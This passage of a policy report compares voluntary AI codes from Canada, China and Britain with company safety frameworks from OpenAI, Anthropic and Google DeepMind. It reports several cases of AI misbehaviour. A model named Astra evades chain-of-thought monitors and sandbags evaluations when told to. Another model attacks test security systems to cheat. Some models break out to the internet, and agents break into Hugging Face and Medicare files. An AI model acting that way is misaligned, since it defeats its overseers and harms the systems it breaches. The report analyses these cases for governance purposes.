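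## Codes agreed in Canada, China and Britain

Canada's industry department published a voluntary AI code in 2023, a Chinese industry alliance released one in 2024, and a British charity drafted a third, the Dumfries House Principles, in 2026 after King Charles brought AI companies together. The Canadian and Chinese codes repeat much of what the White House and the G7 had asked for. Under both, companies should assess risks, red-team their models, protect their systems and disclose what the models can and can't do. But neither code sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back. The British principles are mostly values, so outsiders would struggle to check whether a company follows them.

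### Canada's split between developers and managers

Canada's code for advanced generative AI took effect on 27 September 2023. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) "encouraged" organisations to apply the code's measures, but signatories commit to adopting them. The code covers generative systems that people can adapt to many uses. *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*, from the industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), gives ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples. Narrow tools such as grammar checkers are out of scope.

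The code separates developers, who build a system, from managers, who put it into operation, control access to it and monitor it. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot supplied by another company is only a manager. It would still have duties if it signed the Canadian code, whereas the White House Accord leaves such companies out. ISED (2023) divided the code's 18 measures like this:

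| | Every system in scope | Extra measures for systems open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12 measures, including assessing misuse, building safeguards, red-teaming and recording incidents | Have third parties audit the system before release; publish its capabilities and limits; describe the training data; offer a free way to detect content the system makes |
| Managers | 5 measures, including assessing misuse, monitoring for harmful use and labelling systems that people could mistake for humans | Assess and reduce cybersecurity risks |

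A company that builds a public system and runs it itself has all 18.

The government justifies the extra measures by saying that widely available systems face a wider range of harmful uses. *ISED's Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (Hodgett, Ip and Safnuk, 2023) pointed out that the government's earlier draft did not make this distinction. The distinction saves effort where little can go wrong, such as with a writing tool that only 20 accountants use. But the number of users is a poor guide to danger. If Sieve's developer sells it only to 50 vetted security firms, Sieve is arguably not open to the public. The developer could then skip both the outside audit and the published information about capabilities that a harmless public chatbot would need.

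The Canadian code's demand for an audit was ambitious for 2023, when the White House had asked only for outside red-teamers. However, the code doesn't specify what an audit should cover, who is independent enough to do it or what happens if the system fails it.

### Following one misuse risk between two companies

Suppose Sieve's developer supplies the model to Larch, a company with a public website where small businesses check their software for flaws.

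Before launch, both companies have to assess how people might misuse the system. The developer knows the model best, so it might concentrate on whether Sieve will write a working attack. Larch knows its customers better, so it might realise that nothing stops users from uploading software that belongs to someone else. ISED's *Implementation guide for managers of Artificial intelligence systems* suggests that managers rank risks by likelihood, severity and who would be affected, and run adversarial tests.

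The code requires only the developer to build safeguards against malicious use. This makes sense for refusal training, which Larch can't do. But Larch could easily ask users to prove that they own the software, yet no measure explicitly requires this check before the website opens. Larch's general duty to have a risk management framework covers it only loosely.

After launch, Larch has to monitor for harmful use and the developer has to keep a database of reported incidents. If Larch notices an account submitting the control software of water-treatment plants, the code says it should "inform the developer and/or implement usage controls", so it could close the account without telling anyone. ISED is stricter in its answers to frequently asked questions, where it expects managers to report any incident that may need the developer's help, although Larch still decides which incidents those are.

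That decision matters because an attacker can use several services at once. Suppose five companies run websites on Sieve, and an attacker splits a forbidden program into 30 pieces and sends six to each website. All 30 pieces could be brought together only in the developer's database, and only if all five companies report what they received. The code sets no deadline for these reports and doesn't require anyone to warn the authorities or the water companies.

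Even so, this division of duties fills the gap the EU code leaves for products that other firms build with a developer's model. The Canadian code calls on those firms to do the monitoring.

### Who signed the Canadian code

The government lists 46 signatories. They include Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, which also accepted the White House commitments. Others are the bank CIBC, several research institutes and the body that oversees Quebec's real estate brokers. None of the companies behind ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama is on the list, although the department chose those four systems as examples of what the code should cover. Anthropic and Microsoft are not on the list either.

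The code therefore has little direct influence on the most capable models. It may be more useful to companies that run systems built by others. The government published its guide for these companies and announced six new signatories in March 2025, according to National Law Review (2025). A manager can follow the guide without taking every step, because it is explicitly not a checklist.

The department had intended the code to serve until regulations took effect under a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended ahead of the 2025 election, and Parliament would have to start again with a new one, as MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* explains. Companies that signed in 2023 to prepare for a law now have only the voluntary code.

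### China's industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The signatories include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), and DeepSeek, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading developers, never signed the Seoul commitments.

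China's AI Industry Alliance sponsored the code. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that the alliance is part of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT is a think tank under the industry ministry and helps set national AI standards. The code is voluntary, but its sponsor is much closer to the government than an ordinary trade association is.

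The 2024 text covered safety teams, model testing, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research. In July 2025, CAICT and other institutions launched an expanded version in Shanghai under the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of Chinese research bodies. Secrss (2025) reproduces it in Chinese and English. Its main items are:

- **Safety teams.** Companies name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialised teams to assess risks and define their own "risk baselines". They also take "appropriate" safety measures when they release models as open source.
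- **Testing.** Companies red-team models before releasing or updating them. For large models, they concentrate on general reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as healthcare, finance and law.
- **Data security.** Companies look for data poisoning, meaning deliberate corruption of training data. They encrypt business data and prevent models from revealing trade secrets or private information without permission.
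- **Infrastructure security.** Companies regularly run simulated break-ins, report the weaknesses they find and prepare emergency procedures that make clear who does what.
- **Transparency.** Companies disclose how they manage safety, what their models can and can't do, and what risks the public might face.

The other two items cover frontier safety research and international cooperation.

Under the 2025 text, companies should assess the "abuse" of AI in "frontier fields" and prevent it in "high-risk scenarios", but the text doesn't name any severe form of misuse. It omits biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, all of which are on the G7's list. The testing item is mostly about whether a model works reliably in a hospital or a bank, so a model could do very well in those tests and still help someone make a weapon.

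The risk baselines are the closest thing to thresholds. The English version says they should be "realistic", while the Chinese wording is closer to "suited to actual needs". The company chooses its own baselines, and no rule prevents it from releasing a model that does not meet them. For example, a developer might set a baseline that a model must refuse 95% of dangerous requests, then find that its new model refuses only 91%. It could release the model and still claim to have kept the commitment, because it had defined a baseline and run the test.

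The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities between the 2024 Chinese commitments and the Seoul ones, including red-teaming for severe threats, openness about what models can do and internal structures for safety. But the 2025 Chinese version has no equivalent of the Seoul text's strongest duty, the promise not to develop or release a model whose risk is intolerable. It also doesn't mention model weights or outside evaluators, and its signatories don't promise to watch for misuse by their customers.

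### Evidence that companies follow the Chinese commitments

CAICT planned to work with the signatories on disclosure and on tests to verify what they do. On 24 November 2025, it published its security tests of coding models in full for the first time, as part of a 58-page report on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT therefore has some ability to test models itself, and nobody has an equivalent role under the Canadian code.

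The report is weaker evidence about the signatories, because a CAICT test of a coding model doesn't show that the developer red-teamed the model before release or has a safety team with any influence.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the creation of the association a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China. AI Frontiers asks whether it signals a serious commitment or is "mostly talk". Each signatory could easily help to settle the question by publishing the name of its safety leader, the date on which it red-teamed its latest model and the baseline it used, none of which would help an attacker.

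### What the Dumfries House Principles ask

In September 2026, King Charles invited AI leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland to discuss whether they could support a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that promotes relations between Europe and the United States, then held confidential talks on the principles and published them in London on 4 December.

It isn't clear that any company has formally signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, citing the BBC. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies and Amazon only as participants who contributed. In the same announcement, George Osborne of OpenAI wrote that "we welcome" the principles, which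 is weaker than a promise to follow them. Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI had already made more specific promises in the White House Accord.

Five of the ten principles cover progress, service to people and the environment, the sharing of benefits and burdens, work, and education. The other five, as worded in Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), bear more directly on risk. One is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Others are that power should not be "unaccountable", that humans must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate", and that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". The last extends the principles to the physical world.

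More detailed passages deal with misuse:

- Absolute limits on biological weapons, autonomous replication and attacks on critical systems will require an international agreement, according to a Guardian report relayed by Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).
- Anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards should be held to account, according to the same report.
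- Children and vulnerable adults need particular protection from manipulation.
- "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", as The National quotes the text.

Unlike the Canadian and Chinese codes, the first passage names severe dangers, but it leaves governments to set the limits. The last passage covers the same relationship as the Canadian code, since a deployer is roughly what that code calls a manager.

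### From a principle to a duty that outsiders can check

Suppose a gang uses Larch's website to find a flaw in a hospital's software, and the attack costs the hospital €10 million. The harm was foreseeable, so the developer and Larch should share responsibility proportionately, but the principle doesn't specify the basis for the split. If responsibility is proportional to revenue and Larch keeps 80% of the subscription fees, Larch's share is €8 million. If responsibility is proportional to the ability to prevent the attack, the developer's share might be much larger, because only the developer could have trained Sieve to refuse. Each company could choose the interpretation that favours it and sincerely claim to respect the principle.

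A duty that an outsider can check has to specify who does what, and usually by when. The duties in this table are invented, but they show how the principles could become more specific:

| Principle | A duty that an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Developers and deployers share responsibility for foreseeable harms | A deployer tells the developer about suspected misuse within five days |
| Prudence at the frontier | A developer publishes its risk threshold before it tests a model |
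| Power should not be unaccountable | A developer names the executive who approved each release |
| Safe, honest and transparent by design | A developer publishes its safety test results on the day of release |

Anyone could check the last three from public documents. To check the first, an auditor would need to see the messages between the two companies. An auditor could confirm that the incident database Canada requires exists, but would have no standard for judging whether it was complete.

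Specific duties have a weakness too, because companies can obey the wording and defeat the purpose. Larch could meet its five-day deadline for reporting every suspicious account, but in a message too vague for the developer to use. It would then have failed to take its share of responsibility, and a principle gives critics a basis for saying so. A principle can also cover harms that nobody had thought of when the rules were written.

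This is close to what the Ditchley Foundation intended. It describes the principles as values and limits for judging future choices, and it did not set out to design a system of regulation. In the foundation's announcement, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, wrote that engineers now have to put the principles into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

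Some of the text is already fairly specific. Each principle comes with "practical implications", according to a Politico report cited by Thesis9. One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions about health, justice, education or security. For example, a patient whose hospital used AI to refuse a treatment could ask for a human review. But nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow the principles, and a hospital that refused the request would face no penalty under them.

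Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was pleased with the principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep deciding alone what happens, Thesis9 reports. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to secure a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Such an agreement could set the absolute limits that the principles leave open, though Politico reports that Burnham thinks waiting until the summit would be too slow.

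## How the duties match companies' own safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments called for every signatory to have a safety framework, but a framework is useful only if test results change what the company does. METR lists capability thresholds first among the elements common to published frameworks.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the three oldest frameworks. The latest published versions appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July; version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from 17 April; and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), from April. OpenAI promised to revise its framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but it does not seem to have published a new version by early December.

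### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's system is the most mechanical of the three. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have safeguards even during development.

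OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closed ten hospitals for a week would be terrible but would probably fall below that threshold. OpenAI handles smaller harms under other policies.

OpenAI staff test the model's full ability during development and before release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then recommends which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

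OpenAI would probably rate the hypothetical model Sieve as High. One of its descriptions of that level in cybersecurity is automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", which Sieve does. To reach Critical, Sieve would have to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. These descriptions include no numerical threshold. Sieve's developer knew in advance that the limit was 50 out of 100 networks, whereas OpenAI's advisers have to decide what counts as "many" and "hardened" after seeing the results.

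Google DeepMind's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) added a lower set, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, a tracked level triggers a proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk is significant but not yet critical. Suppose Google put the tracked level for Sieve at 20 networks and the critical level at 50. With a score of 38, Sieve would already need some extra safeguards, and the company would have time to build the stronger ones. A framework with only the critical level would require nothing until Sieve crossed it.

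When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before an external launch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to launch, but the company still judges whether they have met it.

Anthropic used to have a system much like OpenAI's, with a set of safeguards for each level of ability. Since February 2026 its policy has relied more on publication. The company writes Risk Reports, which set out what its models can do, how that could cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for improving its safeguards. Anthropic grades itself on these goals in public, and missing one doesn't oblige it to stop anything.

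For Sieve, Anthropic would therefore have to make a convincing written argument, while OpenAI would have to match the model to a level and apply the safeguards listed for it. A written argument can address dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the levels. It is also easier to distort, because a company that wants to launch can usually find some argument for doing so.

### Where the six duties appear

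The table shows where each framework deals with the six kinds of duty from the first section. Google's entries on incidents and responsibility are based on version 3.0, since version 3.1 mainly changed other parts.

| Duty | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risk | Risk Reports (section 3) | Tests in three tracked categories, during development and before release (section 3) | Early-warning tests, then a full assessment that decides whether the risk is acceptable |
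| Decide whether to proceed | Argument in the Risk Report; any promise to delay depends on competitors (Appendix A) | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical (section 4) | Safety case before launch once a model reaches a critical level |
| Secure the model | Public goals in the Roadmap (section 2) | Controls that meet a "High standard" (Appendix C.3) | Security Level 2+ for misuse risks |
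| Monitor use and report incidents | No section on either | Monitoring as a safeguard against malicious users (Appendix C.1); no deadline for reporting incidents | Aims to tell governments about a serious risk it hasn't mitigated; no deadline |
| Disclose information | Publication of Risk Reports, with redactions, and external review (sections 3.5 and 3.6) | Transparency and external participation (section 5.2) | Involves external parties "where required or appropriate" |
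| Assign responsibility | Governance (section 4) | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and board committee (section 5.1) | Review by internal governance bodies |

The frameworks are most detailed on testing, which the companies were already doing, and least detailed on incidents. None sets a reporting deadline like the EU code's, which is two days for an attack that disables critical infrastructure. This is partly because the companies designed these documents to decide when a model is safe enough to release, and incidents usually happen afterwards. But a framework that stops at release gives the company no way to find out that its thresholds were wrong.

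Google's Security Level 2+ is close to what the EU code requires. It builds on the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Every signatory of the code must defend against these two groups.

OpenAI handles some legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It published the document in May 2026 and said it was meant to address California's law on frontier AI and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). A reader who wants to know what OpenAI has promised now has to read both documents, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

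The table also doesn't show how good each safeguard has to be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, praises the company for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together and for covering models that act against their developer's intent inside the company. But it objects that the safeguards sections don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn’t much of a commitment". That is too harsh on the Critical level, where the framework calls for a halt, but fair for High, where "sufficiently minimize" could mean that red-teamers succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand.

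### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Its staff had come to that conclusion the night before. The company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions.

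At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains a standard for High but not for Critical.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In this kind of training, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results, often with tools that let it run programs. Smaller runs went ahead under the new rules, and the large run restarted on 28 August.

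Four days later, on 1 September, the company published its finding that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, all disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
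- In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer underneath when someone opened a single file.
- It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's account into one with full control.

The second test is a good example of elicitation and careful design, because a perfect score on old flaws might have reflected only memorization. But the threshold refers to real systems, so the findings on the browser and operating system matter most for it.

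Whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule depends on how we read it. On a generous reading, the duty to halt began on 1 September, when the company decided that Astra was Critical, and by then it had described the safeguards such a model needs. On a stricter reading, the company had good reason to think the rule applied in early August, and it should have stopped all development until it had written down the standard for those safeguards. I find the stricter reading more natural, since the clause is meant to prevent work on a dangerous model before anyone knows how to contain it. If a company can train for three more weeks while it decides whether a threshold applies, it has a reason to decide slowly. But OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing its doubts within a day, and for pauses it describes as costly.

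OpenAI hasn't published a Critical standard, so outsiders couldn't check the result against one. It instead published a list of dangers to cover, which were criminals using the model and the model acting without authorisation, and described what it had done about each.

### How good Astra's safeguards are

Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

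That is a large improvement, but a criminal can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and the test requests are deliberately difficult, so this is only an illustration. The risk from repeated attempts explains why OpenAI doesn't rely on refusals alone. It also uses separate programs to check users' requests and the model's answers for misuse, and it gives accounts that seem risky a version of the model that refuses more.

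To test whether Astra would act on its own, OpenAI recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried it.

A result of zero attempts is more reassuring the more tests were run, but OpenAI's account doesn't include the number of tests. With no attempts in 30 tests, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%, while with none in 3,000 it would be at most about 0.1%. The model might also have recognised the test, since OpenAI had based it on a widely reported incident.

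OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, gives another reason for caution. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, and the company found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught, and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stresses that it found this mainly when it instructed the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, the company was relying more on monitoring while its newest model was becoming harder to monitor.

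### Who can use Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. A small group of testers got them first, and customers of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, were to get them next.

Everyone else got a version with more interruptions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user may have to review a flagged action. If a company runs Astra through its own software, the task stops when an action is flagged. For example, a small firm that uses Astra to update its accounts overnight might find the job unfinished in the morning because one step looked like hacking.

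Sieve's developer, discussed in the section on the EU code, also chose to restrict access. OpenAI did so again on 5 November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI released the model only to selected customers in its strictest access tier and planned to extend it to everyone approved for that tier.

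Given these numbers, vetting customers is clearly worthwhile, but an approved customer can still lose control of an account through its employees, passwords or laptops. If OpenAI approved 500 firms and each had a 1% chance per year of losing control of an account, it should expect five such losses a year. Whether OpenAI met the framework's rule on safeguards would then depend largely on how quickly it noticed them.

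### OpenAI's unfinished revision

On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to cover training as well as release. It has since described its current practice in much more detail. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was working on a framework to put this into rules.

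In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company now handles research, employee use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarises the main points. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains its models in closed environments without live internet access, and tests those environments by having teams of models try to break out. If a model reaches the internet anyway, the system pauses the work and alerts security staff. A control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

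The company has used its power to stop, pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when that model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, four outside organizations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, with rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This goes beyond most codes in this report, which ask for outside testers but rarely ask companies to host them on site.

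Much of this is stricter than version 2. But the new rules appear in a blog post, which only describes what OpenAI does now, rather than in its framework, which states what it will do even when that becomes expensive. Until OpenAI adds the rules to its framework, it could drop the 35-second stop without changing any formal commitment.

The delay also matters for self-improvement. In November OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the High level in that category, EconoTimes reports. Version 2 lists only one safeguard specific to that level, good security. The duty to halt applies only at the Critical level, where a model can fully automate AI research or make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI wrote that it would need to have made "significant progress" on larger safety investments by the time it reached High, but didn't say how to measure that progress.

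It is also unclear who inside OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the breach. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The framework gives the key role to the Safety Advisory Group, so a reorganisation wouldn't make it unworkable, but the group still needs someone to run the tests and write the reports it reads.

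### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

In the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, traces this commitment to the first version in 2023, in which Anthropic promised to pause both development and deployment if it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

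Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and an appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors. The company would delay development if it thought it was ahead and that the risk of catastrophe was significant, but it would not have to do so without a significant lead. Version 3.4 still included the appendix.

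Anthropic (2026) presented the change as keeping what had worked in the policy and making its decisions more transparent. Its reasons for giving up the pledge were broadly these:

- If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might be less safe.
- Tests had turned out to be less conclusive than the company had hoped. It often could not show that a model was dangerous, or that it wasn't.
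- Some safeguards for the highest levels, such as protection against the best-equipped governments, may be impossible for a company to build without help from a state.
- Governments had done less about AI safety than Anthropic expected in 2023.

The third reason is the most persuasive. A company that makes a promise it can't keep will eventually have to reinterpret the promise or stop, and it is more honest to say so in advance. The second reason is weaker, because the old policy could have handled inconclusive tests by treating the model as dangerous until proven otherwise, as Anthropic had done before.

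Critics accepted some of this but were still worried. Transformer titled its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that without firm thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

I think the biggest problem is that the pledge requires a company to stop only if it has a significant lead. Suppose four companies build equally dangerous models within two months of each other. None would have to stop, even if all four knew that their safeguards were inadequate. The pledge would work only when one company was comfortably ahead and had the least to lose by pausing. It would not restrain companies that were close together, even though racing is most dangerous then.

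If one company had paused alone under the old pledge, the public would still have faced three dangerous models from the other companies. But governments might have taken the pause as stronger evidence than any report that the company's own experts were frightened, and employees at the other three companies might have cited it as an example.

OpenAI's framework has a milder clause of the same kind. If another developer releases a model with High capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as it announces the change and still protects the public better than the other developer does. The announcement requirement is valuable because it lets outsiders judge whether the other developer's model justified the change.

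Anthropic has replaced the lost pledge with regular reports, some of which are reviewed by people outside the company. These are real gains, because a Risk Report describes how the company reasons about models it has already built, whereas the old policy set out what it would do at a threshold. But an external reviewer can only criticize an unconvincing report, since the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait until the reviewer agrees.

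### What precedents and grades show

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues tested whether companies could follow the EU code. They used the third draft, whose safety section had 16 commitments, compared with ten in the final version. For each measure, they searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety frameworks and system cards, for descriptions of similar practices.

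For most of the measures, documents from at least five companies contain relevant passages. This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent the duties from scratch. Some measures could hardly have had precedents. For example, no company routinely notified the AI Office, because the office had only just been set up.

However, a measure can have precedents at five companies without being common practice. Suppose a study covers 12 companies and 60 measures, and finds that exactly five companies follow each measure. That makes 300 matches, so the average company would follow only 25 of the 60 measures. A precedent at only one company shows that the measure is possible for that company, with its money and staff. A developer with 60 employees might find it much harder.

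The passages are also promises and descriptions, and Stelling and colleagues did not set out to judge whether any company complied. A company that wrote that it monitors for insider threats counts as a precedent regardless of how many people it assigns to the task.

SaferAI's evaluation, mentioned in the section on Seoul, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, how it treats them, and how it governs the process. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, but a company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored 52%.

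Even the best framework was well behind what its competitors had shown to be possible, and a company that copied all of them would still have missed almost half the points. The most common gaps were in central areas. Companies generally didn't state in numbers how much risk they would accept, didn't say which capabilities would make them pause development, and had no systematic way to look for risks that nobody had thought of.

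These scores are harsh partly because of the standard they use. Engineers can estimate how often a valve in a power plant fails because thousands of valves have failed. Nobody has comparable data on models that help people make weapons, so a number for acceptable risk might look more scientific than it is. But a company can still write down how many deaths it would tolerate at a given probability and admit that its estimate of the risk is rough.

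The grades are also partly out of date. SaferAI published them in 2025, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced their frameworks. Anthropic's change probably strengthened its framework in one respect and weakened it in another, since it added external review and removed a rule on pausing. Of the three companies, only OpenAI still uses the text that SaferAI graded.

### When a state makes the framework compulsory

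GovAI notes that companies' safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. These laws now require some of what the companies once did voluntarily.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which would take about four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, the most important of which is to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks.

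| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who needs a published framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

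The date for New York's law, the RAISE Act, comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

California defines a catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI defines severe harm. Under the state's law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its threshold at thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that did $5 billion in damage would therefore meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's, which helps explain why the company keeps a second document for its legal duties.

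The duty to follow a framework has changed the most. Before 2026 it was only a promise, but California law now requires companies to follow their frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a company's compliance with its framework. This gives outsiders a better remedy than they had under the White House commitments.

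The states did not choose the thresholds, however. California requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous and how it will respond, but does not require the developer to decide well. Birch, the hypothetical company from the Seoul section, could publish its lenient threshold and follow it without violating the framework duty.

Companies can also legally weaken a framework. If a large developer makes a material change, California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic removed its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect, and the law did not prevent this. The law does make vague promises made for publicity riskier, because a company must now keep each commitment for as long as it remains in the framework. This also gives careful lawyers a reason to remove firm promises.

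A $1 million fine in California would be small for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, though the EU's maximum fine for the same company would be hundreds of millions of dollars. The deadlines for reporting incidents may matter more than the fines. A company that has to report a dangerous failure to a state within 72 hours needs staff and systems that can detect one, and none of the three frameworks sets such a deadline.

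## Two 2026 incidents tested against the codes

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how the codes work when something goes wrong. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that uses tools and takes many steps by itself) accessed non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this only in August. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

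OpenAI had accepted the White House, Seoul and EU codes by then and had reported under the G7 code. It signed the White House Accord in September, after both incidents.

### How the agents reached Hugging Face

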